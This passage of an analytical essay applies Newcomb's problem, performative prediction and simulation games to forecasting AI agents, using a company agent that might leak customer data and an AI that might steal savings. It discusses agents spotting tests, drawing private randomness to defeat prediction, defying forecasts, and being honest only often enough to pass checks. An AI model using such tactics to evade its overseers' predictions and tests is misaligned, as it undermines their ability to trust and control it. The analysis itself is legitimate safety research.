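Even if the company runs the copy and keeps the result to itself, acting on the forecast can reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong. Similarly, the company's agent can infer from its access to real accounts that the company predicted it wouldn't leak. An agent built to defy forecasts would then leak.

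The company can avoid this by predicting what the agent would do if it had access and knew that access meant a forecast of no leak. To test this, it can give the copy fake access and the same knowledge, then watch what it does. If the copy defies the forecast by leaking, the company withholds access, and its prediction that the agent would have leaked with access is still correct. This works only if the copy can't tell that its access is fake, so evaluation awareness is a problem here too.

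### Public forecasts that come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible when the forecast had to be public, because people would react to it and change the outcome. For example, if a forecast of light traffic on a road leads drivers to switch to that road, traffic there increases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern in 1954. The three economists showed that forecasters can account for the effect of a public forecast if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

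Let p be the published probability of an act, and R(p) the real probability once the agent has seen it. The forecast is correct if

p = R(p)

A solution must exist if the curve of R(p) against p has no breaks. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where R(p) = p and ends on or below it. It must therefore meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast is correct wherever it does.

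An agent that acts with probability 1 minus the forecast makes every forecast wrong except 50%. If the forecast is 30%, for example, it acts 70% of the time. Scriven used nearly this example to argue that an agent can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as single ones, but he seems to have missed the exception at 50%.

He was right, however, that Simon's result doesn't cover sudden reactions. In a close election, voters might desert a candidate as soon as a poll puts the candidate ahead, so the outcome jumps just as the forecast passes 50%. A program that acts only when the forecast is below 50% has no correct forecast, because its R(p) drops from 1 to 0 without ever equalling p. A single agent that never randomises must react in jumps if it reacts at all, because its probability of acting is always 0 or 1. A rate over a million conversations can change much more smoothly, since different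 conversations may switch at different forecast values. Public forecasts of rates are therefore more likely to have a correct value than public predictions of single cases.

### Finding the correct forecast, and wanting to publish it

Knowing that a correct forecast exists doesn't tell the company what it is. Suppose the agent reads the company's published leak rate and becomes more careful the higher it is, so that

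R(p) = 0.10 − 0.6p

until the leak rate reaches zero. If the company publishes 10%, the real rate will be 4%. If it then publishes 4%, the rate will rise to 7.6%, and publishing that will bring it down to about 5.4%. The company will gradually close in on 6.25%, the one forecast that comes true. Repeated updating works here because each change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general version of this condition for machine-learning systems that developers keep retraining on the results of their own predictions. The agent that acts with probability 1 − p fails it. Starting from 30%, the forecasts would alternate between 30% and 70% forever.

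A forecaster paid for accuracy may still not want to publish 6.25%. One common score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a leak as 1 and no leak as 0, so lower is better. Publishing 6.25% scores about 0.059. Publishing 10% makes the agent leak less often, so the forecast is wrong, but it scores 0.042 because the agent's behaviour becomes easier to predict. The forecaster does best by publishing 16.7%, which stops the agent from leaking at all and scores 0.028.

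*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen with any strictly proper scoring rule, a rule that gives honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. It can happen even when the agent reacts only mildly and only one forecast would come true. The company might not mind fewer leaks, but it could no longer trust the published number. If the agent reacted in the opposite way, the same incentive could push the forecaster to increase leaks.

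*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomised forecasts can pass demanding tests even when a small change in the forecast can sharply change the reaction. If a program acts only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can toss a coin each time to decide between publishing 49% and 51%. The program then acts half the time and the forecasts average 50%, so any check that treats nearly equal forecasts alike will find almost nothing wrong. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from observed outcomes, without knowing in advance how people or programs will react.

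But passing these tests doesn't make a forecast useful. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone who takes the 49% and 51% forecasts at face value can't tell from them when the program will act. A different problem arises when an agent does what people expect of it, because every forecast then comes true (R(p) = p). A forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting any single act, while a forecast of 0% would be right every time. If the act is a leak, the company should publish 0%, but it would then be choosing the agent's behaviour as much as predicting it.

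### When the agent can work out the forecast

Lewis and Richardson assumed that the agent wants to win its contest with the predictor. Decision theorists have found a case, called "agent simulates predictor", in which winning leaves the agent worse off.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the predictor's forecast. If it does this before choosing, it knows what is in the opaque box, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without following the agent's calculations, because it only has to notice that the agent will find out the forecast and take both boxes whatever the forecast is. So it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't work out the forecast, and took one box because it trusted the predictor, would have got $1,000,000.

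The case also bears on the earlier argument that an agent can't be very intelligent if a less intelligent system can predict it. Here the less intelligent system predicts correctly by reasoning from a simple outline of the agent, and the outline can be that simple because the agent is more intelligent.

Mathematical versions of the problem replace simulation with proof, which shows more exactly what goes wrong. In one version, the predictor uses the standard axioms of arithmetic to search for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory to search for proofs about its own payoffs, only up to a certain length. It can't retrace the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor's axioms are sound and that the forecast will therefore match its choice. It concludes that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

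If the two swap resources, the agent can retrace the predictor's search, but its weaker axioms can't establish that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It learns the forecast, treats it as a settled fact and takes both boxes. The predictor can prove in advance that the agent will do this. So the agent does well when it has a reason to trust the predictor and hasn't yet seen the forecast, and badly when it sees the forecast without such a reason.

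The proposed solutions all have the agent settle its choice before it knows too much. It could choose a policy at the start, before working out the forecast, and stick to it. Or it could decide early in its deliberation, while its reasoning is still simple enough for a slower predictor to follow, and use the remaining time for something else. If it plays many rounds, it can learn from experience that the $1,000,000 tends to be there when it takes one box and avoids calculations the predictor can't follow. Experience gives it little reason to act this way if it cares mostly about the present round or knows that the round is the last. It might still learn to decide early by practising beforehand on smaller versions of the problem, but it could also realise too late that an early decision would have been better.

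The predictor's accuracy in this problem depends on the agent's motives as well as on computing power. One objection is that the problem is badly posed, because an agent so much more powerful than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite. But this agent, unlike Scriven's, wants money and gains nothing from surprising anyone. If a company screens a powerful agent with a small, cheap model, the model might forecast the agent well only as long as being predictable serves the agent's aims.

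It is also debatable whether taking both boxes is a mistake. A two-boxer would say that an agent that knows what is in the boxes has every reason to take both, and was unlucky to face a predictor that punishes this.

### Private randomness

An agent can make its choices unpredictable, even to a smarter predictor, by tossing a coin. If the coin is fair, any predictor is right half the time, no matter how much computing power it has or how much it knows about the agent. With n equally likely options, it is right 1/n of the time.

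An operator who controls the random numbers used in a language model's sampling can usually still predict its choices by giving the same numbers to a copy. To prevent this, the agent has to get a random number from a source the predictor can't see, and the number must not exist until the forecast is final. An agent with tools could take it from a website that publishes readings from a physical process, or from the exact millisecond at which the next customer's message arrives. Scriven recommends quantum devices, which he considers unpredictable in principle, but thinks people can also improvise a mental procedure about as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. An operator can cut off such sources during a test, but the forecast will then cover the real deployment only if the operator cuts them off there too.

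Lewis and Richardson insist that choosing at random is different from defying the forecast. An agent that flips a coin is only as unpredictable as the coin, whereas Scriven's agent was supposed to defeat predictors even in a universe without randomness. Scriven calculated how much more an agent could gain by defying the forecast than by choosing at random. If surprising the predictor is worth u, an agent that always defies the forecast gets u, and one that picks at random among n options gets u(1 − 1/n) on average. The difference is u/n, which is half of u with two options but 1% of u with a hundred, so an agent with many options can do almost as well by choosing at random as by knowing the exact prediction.

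Adding options can also help an agent avoid being predicted. In Scriven's Cold War example, an attacker picks one of two cities, and a defender who concentrates all its missiles on the right one stops the attack 75% of the time. A defender who guesses between them has a 37.5% chance of stopping the attack (50% × 75%). If the attacker considers five cities, that chance falls to 15% (20% × 75%).

An agent that decides by tossing a coin can defeat only a predictor that must commit before the toss, like the one in Newcomb's problem. Even there, the agent would be unpredictable but would never get the million, because of Nozick's rule against random choices. Like ordinary sampling, a coin doesn't stop the company from forecasting how often the agent will do something, and the company can decide against releasing it based on that rate alone. A coin also can't get a leak past a filter that reads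 each message before it goes out, because the coin has already landed by then.

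## What a predicted agent should choose

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that wants money and gains nothing from surprising anyone still has to decide whether to take one box or both. One-boxers argue that they end up richer, while two-boxers argue that the boxes are already filled, so the choice can't change what's in them. Philosophers still disagree about which argument to follow.

### The case for each choice

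Nozick made the case for taking both boxes more vivid by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the player knows the friend would advise taking both, because that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it's empty. It seems odd to reject advice that a better-informed friend would give in either case.

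The best reply comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT whom Neal quotes. Ahmed argues that a player's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the player learns the contents. Taking one box can therefore be right before the player looks, and taking both can be right afterwards. Two-boxers find this hard to accept, because the player knows before looking that they should take both whatever they find.

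One-boxers argue that their choice is right because they end up richer, an argument philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers answer that the predictor offered the two groups different choices. A typical one-boxer could have had $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount, while a typical two-boxer could have had nothing or $1,000 and took the larger. On this view, one-boxers are richer only because the predictor rewards a mistake.

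That answer is consistent, but it is harder to believe when the predictor is very good. Suppose the player can practise with play money. The opaque box is full every time they take it alone and empty every time they take both, even when they choose in strange ways. After a few hundred rounds, few players would still think they could take both boxes and find the opaque one full.

### How accurate the predictor must be

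EDT doesn't need anything like a perfect predictor. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, the same for both choices. The expected winnings are

- one box: 1,000,000R
- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

One box is better when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, which means

R > 0.5 + 1,000/(2 × 1,000,000) = 0.5005

Taking one box instead of two raises the probability of a full box from 1 − R to R. The million is worth a thousand times the sure $1,000, so EDT favors one box if this probability rises by more than 0.001, which requires R above 0.5005. With a 90% accurate predictor, EDT values one box at $900,000 and both at $101,000. The threshold for R depends on the prizes and would be 0.55 if the opaque box could hold only $10,000.

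CDT has no such threshold and recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is 99.99% accurate. It uses the same probability p that the box is full for either choice, because the choice can't affect the contents. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. Evidential decision theory (EDT) already favours taking one box when the predictor is right 51% of the time, because the expected payoff is $510,000, compared with $491,000 for taking both. Anyone who takes one box only when the predictor is nearly perfect must therefore have some reason besides EDT.

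EDT's advice looks stranger when the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. EDT still recommends taking one box, because that gives a 20% chance of the million, while taking both gives only a 10% chance. But a player who takes one box gives up a certain $1,000 and has an 80% chance of leaving with nothing.

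### Group statistics and copies of the agent

These calculations must use the predictor's accuracy for this particular player, given everything the player knows. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle with a 99% success rate asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Before choosing, she can therefore work out that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both, despite the oracle's record.

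One of Neal's numerical examples shows how a predictor could do well by knowing only which of two groups a player belongs to. The larger group has 80% of the players, and 5% of them take one box. In the smaller group, 55% do. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, well above EDT's threshold. But a player who knows the method and their own group also knows the probability that the box is full, which is 100% or 13.9% whatever they choose. EDT and CDT therefore recommend different choices only if the player doesn't know the method or doesn't know their group.

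Neal argues that the player should take both boxes even then, and compares the problem to one about smoking. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, but quitting wouldn't remove it. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Defenders of EDT can agree too, if the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, because someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking provides no more.

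This defence fails if everyone has the same desire and the lesion affects how people make decisions. Deciding to smoke is then the first sign of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks abstaining is still a mistake, and that a group-based forecast has the same structure as the lesion case. Something in the player's background affects both the choice and the forecast, and changing the choice doesn't change the background.

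To support this, he describes a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone in a population. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people there would take one box, and none otherwise. The players know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. A player who feels typical will treat their own choice as 80% reliable evidence of the majority's, so EDT recommends taking one box. Yet within any such population, the two-boxers are $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. People in mostly one-boxing populations are richer than people in mostly two-boxing ones, but nobody chooses their population.

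The best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison was the average behaviour of other models, which used no information about the target model. A company that relied on this predictor would decide whether to give its agent access to customer accounts based on what other agents had done. If the agent got access, it would have little reason to think that its own restraint had earned it.

A forecast made by running a copy of the agent can be just as accurate but support a different argument. Suppose an operator fills the opaque box according to a deterministic copy's choice 54% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin. The forecast is right 77% of the time (54% plus half of 46%), and both this accuracy and EDT's calculation are the same as with the two groups. But part of the forecast now comes from the agent's own reasoning. Whenever the operator uses the copy, the agent can't take both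 boxes and find the opaque one full, unless something malfunctions.

In a case with no predictor, two identical deterministic programs receive identical inputs, and each chooses between sending the other $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000. Each wants money only for itself. They must make the same choice, so they will both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. CDT recommends keeping the $1,000, because neither program's choice can affect the other's. This is much harder to defend than taking both boxes when the prediction is based on a group average. FDT recommends sending the million, because it treats both choices as one output of the same procedure. FDT gives a reason to one-box against a group-based predictor only to the extent that the group's choices came from the player's own procedure.

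### Whether the agent may be the simulation

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that even a CDT agent should take one box if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. If the predictor has to simulate the agent in full detail, the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. If it is, taking one box literally causes the predictor to fill the real box. Aaronson, who considers himself a one-boxer, finds this the only justification for taking one box that makes sense.

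Let s be the probability the agent gives to being the simulation, and suppose it cares only about the real agent's money. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 for the real agent if this is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it isn't. One box is better when

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) > 0, so s > 1,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.1%

At s = 0.5, the expected gain is $499,500. The agent would have to be about 99.9% sure that it is the real one to justify taking both boxes.

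The right value of s is less obvious when the predictor doesn't always run a copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent and fills the box at random when it doesn't, so it is right 75% of the time. Under "halfing", the agent learns nothing about the coin from finding itself in front of the boxes, so it gives a 1/2 chance to there being a simulation and a 1/4 chance to being the simulated copy. The rival view, "thirding", is that the agent should count the agents that could be having this experience, one if the predictor doesn't simulate and two if it does, and give each of the three a probability of 1/3. So s is 1/4 under halfing and 1/3 under thirding, both far above 0.1%.

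Thirding also gives the same accuracy threshold as EDT. If the predictor runs a simulation with probability t and guesses at random otherwise, its accuracy is (1 + t)/2, and a thirder sets s = t/(1 + t). The inequality above then gives t > 0.001, which means an accuracy above 0.5005. With halfing, s = t/2 and the threshold is about 0.501. So a CDT agent that reasons this way will almost always act like an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, although for a different reason.

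The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The agent can't tell which run it is in.** An agent that reliably recognises tests knows when it is the real one, and CDT then tells it to take both boxes. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the argument as well as the forecast.
- **The simulated agent cares about the real one's money.** A simulation that cares only about itself gets nothing either way, so the agent should choose as if it were real. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a person who doesn't know which of the two they are. An AI system, however, could have whatever goals its training gave it.
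- **The predictor runs something the agent could be.** If it uses a table of group averages, no simulated agent exists, s is zero, and CDT recommends both boxes again.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid the last assumption by identifying with anything that reliably acts as it does, even a prediction that isn't a simulation. They prove that if the forecast changes smoothly with the agent's policy, the agent can assign probabilities to being the prediction in a way that makes the best policy one that CDT permits. If the forecast can change abruptly, there are problems where no reasonable assignment does this. The mathematics also works for statistical forecasts, but it is hard to see why an agent should believe it might be one.

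Even when the assumptions hold, the result depends on the stakes. If access to customer accounts is worth only twice as much to the company's agent as what it could gain by leaking, restraint is the better choice only if s exceeds 1/3. It is also unclear whether two identical runs of an AI player would be two conscious beings or one, which is partly why Neal limits his conclusions to humans.

Copies needn't all do the same thing, either. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and every copy can choose randomly and independently. Neal calculates that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%. If one simulation happens to take both boxes, the other two still form a majority for one box. The real player also takes both boxes occasionally and collects the extra $1,000. The expected gain over always taking one box is eight cents.

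### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Suppose both boxes are transparent and the player can see $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both, since the player already sees what the boxes contain and the choice gives no further evidence about it. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because the predictor would probably have left the other box empty for a player whose procedure takes both boxes on seeing the million.

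Considered as a single act, taking both is plainly worth $1,000 more. But the predictor made its forecast before the player saw anything, so it had to consider the player's policy, which covers both of the things the player might see. There are four policies without randomness:

| If the large prize is there | If it is missing | Forecast that would be correct | Player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
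| Take one | Take one | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Transparent boxes make the forecast public, so the last two policies produce the self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts described earlier. If the predictor is usually right, the safest way to get the million is to be someone who takes one box whatever they see.

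In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. But Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor relies on a person's DNA at birth, no later commitment can affect the prediction, so CDT gives the person no reason to make one.

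The company's agent faces a transparent-box Newcomb problem whenever it works on real accounts, because its access shows that the company predicted it would not leak. Leaking might then serve its aims best as a single act, even though a policy of leaking would have kept it from getting access. Parfit's hitchhiker, who must decide whether to keep a promise after it has already secured his rescue, faces the same kind of choice.

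Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that a choice should depend on the options the agent actually has. In one example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the threat has already been made and the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

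Whether FDT gives this advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens one in every hundred people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs at most $1, so FDT would also recommend paying. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than about one in a million people who would refuse. The example is therefore a fair objection to FDT only if the blackmailer is almost infallible, in which case hardly anyone who would refuse is ever threatened.

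In a January 2019 comment on Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT argued that the situations in which FDT agents do worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and uncommon if it is merely good. Another defender, dxu, argued that the person considering the threat may be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whom the blackmailer imagines in order to predict the real victim's response. In that case, refusing helps ensure that the blackmailer never makes the threat.

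Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he decided could make him hypothetical. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he would judge a theory by its results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it, and on that test CDT agents usually do better. He admits he can't prove this is the right test. The disagreement is partly about what a theory of rational choice is for.

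Two of Schwarz's other objections don't depend on the choice of test. First, applying FDT requires working out what would happen if a fixed mathematical procedure gave a different output than it actually does. That is like working out what would follow if 7 were even, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to do it. Second, FDT can take into account effects unrelated to the agent's own reputation or habits. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make them miserable, but whose father probably faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends that they have children and be miserable, although they already exist.

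Much of this dispute matters less to a developer, because training sets a policy before anyone forecasts it. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider which situations an agent's dispositions will lead it into. He adds that the engineer could get the benefits of FDT by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. FDT also wouldn't be the best design everywhere, since someone might set out to punish agents that use it. The commenter of January 2019 replied that someone could punish any theory's followers this way, so the problem isn't specific to FDT.

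### What learning agents settle on

Developers usually train an agent with rewards rather than giving it a decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such an agent learns when others predict it. In the standard mathematical model of this training, rewards depend on the agent's situation and its action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they can also depend directly on its policy, including the probabilities of actions it didn't take.

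Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The experiment would probably favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents would be worth the extra travel time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, other drivers may cut in front of them more often. Careful driving is then slower than it was in the experiment, and part of the safety benefit disappears. There are already reports of people bullying cautious self-driving cars.

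Bell and colleagues also turn Newcomb's problem into a repeated game with smaller prizes. The transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The average rewards are

- for taking one box: 10p
- for taking both: 10p + 5
- for the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

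The paper deals with *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of each act's reward and usually choose the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes try another. If such a learner nearly always takes one box, the opaque box is nearly always full. When it tries taking both, it gets 15 instead of 10, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the reward falls towards 5. By then, trying one box usually earns nothing, so the learner has no reason to go back.

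Bell and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They show that a learner whose estimates become accurate, that increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate, and that never stops exploring can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it uses is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes every time qualifies. A learner that stopped exploring early could go on taking one box, because it would never find out that taking both adds 5.

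The result also depends on whether the predictor forecasts each act or only how often the learner takes one box. If it predicts each act with a fixed accuracy, including the learner's experiments, the opaque box is usually empty when the learner takes both, so the learner finds that taking one box earns more. If it forecasts only the rate, the learner can reach the wrong conclusion, because a rare experiment hardly changes that rate and so has little effect on whether the opaque box is full. A company that decides an agent's access from a forecast of how often it leaks information could therefore teach the agent that leaking occasionally is worthwhile.

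Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but learning may not lead to it. In a game called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always takes the act it currently favours can't do that, so its preferred city keeps switching. In a variant with unequal rewards, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough found the best mixture, two-thirds to one-third. For another game, they prove that a broad class of learners, including some that reduce their randomness gradually, almost surely never settles.

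These theorems don't cover methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers often use to train language models. They also don't cover learners that assign values to whole policies instead of acts, and such learners can learn that one-boxing earns more.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent, which evaluates whole policies and picks the one with the best worst-case result across a set of possible worlds. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes were $10 and $1, and a predictor of adjustable accuracy read the agent's policy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, as the formula for EDT's threshold implies. They also report that the agent chose the best policies in Death in Damascus and another of Bell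 and colleagues' games.

However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about which environment it was in. Any program that calculated the average reward of each policy would have made the same choice. The experiment shows that comparing whole policies avoids the problem that value-based learners have, but it doesn't show that an agent could discover this from its own rewards.

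## Games in which a developer can run the AI first

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor always makes a forecast, and the forecast's cost and its value to the predictor play no role. A real predictor has to decide whether a forecast is worth the money, and the agent may try to guess whether the predictor made one. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this situation as a *simulation game*, in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do before making their own move. The other player knows about this option but can't tell whether the first player has used it.

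### Trusting an AI with savings

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI that would manage the money and earn $50,000, to be split equally between Alice and Bobble. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000. If Alice can only trust the AI or decline the offer, she declines, because Bobble would make $150,000 by stealing and only $25,000 by being honest.

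Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and see what it will do. If she does this, she trusts the AI only when it turns out to be honest. The table shows what each of them gains, with Alice's amount first.

| | The AI is honest | The AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | $25,000 / $25,000 | −$100,000 / $150,000 |
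| Alice walks away | $0 / $0 | $0 / $0 |
| Alice runs it first | $18,000 / $25,000 | −$7,000 / $0 |

If Alice always ran the AI and Bobble always supplied an honest one, the arrangement would not be stable, because Alice could save $7,000 by trusting the AI without running it first. Once she did that regularly, Bobble would do better by stealing. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, they can cooperate only if both are somewhat unpredictable.

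Let d be the probability that Bobble supplies an AI that steals. Alice's average gain is

- if she trusts it blindly: 25,000(1 − d) − 100,000d
- if she runs it first: 25,000(1 − d) − 7,000

The developer will sometimes run the AI first and sometimes skip the run only if both options have the same expected cost. A run costs $7,000 and has probability d of saving her $100,000, so 100,000d = 7,000 and d = 7%.

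Bobble earns $25,000 from an honest AI whether or not Alice runs it. A dishonest AI earns Bobble $150,000 if Alice trusts it without running it, and nothing if she runs it. The two AIs earn Bobble the same amount on average when Alice trusts without running with probability 25,000/150,000 = 1/6, so she runs the AI with probability 5/6.

Alice then gains 25,000 × 0.93 − 7,000 = $16,250 on average, and Bobble gains $25,000. Without the option of running the AI, both would get nothing. Theft still happens about 1.2% of the time, but only when Bobble cheats and Alice skips the run.

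The game also has an equilibrium without cooperation. If Bobble's AI steals at least 72% of the time, a run costs Alice more than she can expect to gain from it, so she walks away without paying for one. Bobble then earns nothing whichever AI it builds, so it has no reason to change.

In this game, Bobble decides what AI to build and Alice plays against Bobble, so the AI makes no strategic choices. The game assumes that a test run reveals exactly what the AI will do, and that the AI either can't tell it is being tested or can't react to this. Kovařík and colleagues point out that Bobble might also show Alice fake code, or change the code after sharing it.

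They prove that the benefit appears in every game where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, apart from some special cases involving ties. These are games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. If simulating that player takes few enough resources, some equilibrium with simulation makes both players better off than they could be without it.

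### Why cheaper runs need not mean more runs

If the programmer charged less, one might expect Alice to run the AI more often. But replacing the $7,000 with a general cost c changes only Bobble's behaviour. The AI steals with probability c/100,000, while Alice still runs it five times out of six:

| Cost of a run | Chance that the AI steals | Chance that Alice runs it | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
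| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 |

Alice has to run the AI just often enough to make stealing no better for Bobble than honesty. How often depends on how much Bobble could steal, not on the programmer's fee. With a lower fee, Alice needs less suspicion to make checking worthwhile, so Bobble has to be more honest to keep her willing to trust blindly at all. If the fee is above $20,000, the cooperative equilibrium disappears because Alice would lose money on average.

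Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the cost changes, the simulating player's strategy can change only at a finite number of breakpoints. In the trust game, Alice runs the AI every time only if someone pays her more than the run costs. So if testing AI systems became much cheaper, developers might get safer systems without running more tests.

### When running the other player does harm

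Suppose Alice invites someone to join a startup that would give each of them a payoff of 100. Her partner would put the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice could try to guess the password and steal the money, which would raise her payoff to 200, but a wrong guess would send her to prison, with a payoff of −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try, and the startup goes ahead.

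If Alice can run an exact copy of her partner for less than 100, she can learn the password and profit by stealing the money. Her partner foresees this and turns down the startup, so both get nothing. Both would have preferred simulation to be too expensive to use. An AI agent that holds passwords or trade secrets could lose business in the same way if anyone could run a copy of it. The example is a little too pessimistic as a prediction, though, because a partner who wanted the startup to succeed would try to make copying harder.

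Simulation can also hurt the player who does it. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when nobody can simulate. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which these payoffs are swapped. If the other player expects to be simulated, it effectively moves first, and it can choose an action that leaves the simulator with a less profitable best response.

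In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. There is no quick general way to tell which of these effects will dominate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players, although it is easy for most games when simulation takes few resources.

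### An AI that can randomise

In these games, the developer can run the AI to predict exactly what it will do in a given case. If the AI bases its choice on a random number that nobody else can see, the developer can predict only how often it will make each choice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this can eliminate the benefit of running the AI first.

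Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Alice can lend $100,000 to an AI that would make a profit of $40,000, split equally with its maker, or steal the $100,000. A run costs her $2,000 and reveals the probability p that the AI will be honest. Once she has paid for the run, the money is gone whatever she does, so she trusts the AI whenever

20,000p − 100,000(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 100/120 ≈ 83.3%

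The maker can foresee this. An AI that is always honest earns the maker $20,000, while one that is honest 83.3% of the time earns an average of about $33,300 and still passes Alice's check. But with the second AI, Alice only breaks even on the loan and can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to pay for a run. If she won't run the AI, the maker has no reason to supply an honest one, and Alice walks away.

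Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the AI partly, for example by registering her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. Suppose that under partial trust, an honest AI earns each side $10,000, and a dishonest one takes only $25,000. Full trust is then better for Alice when

20,000p − 100,000(1 − p) ≥ 10,000p − 25,000(1 − p), which means p ≥ 75/85 ≈ 88.2%

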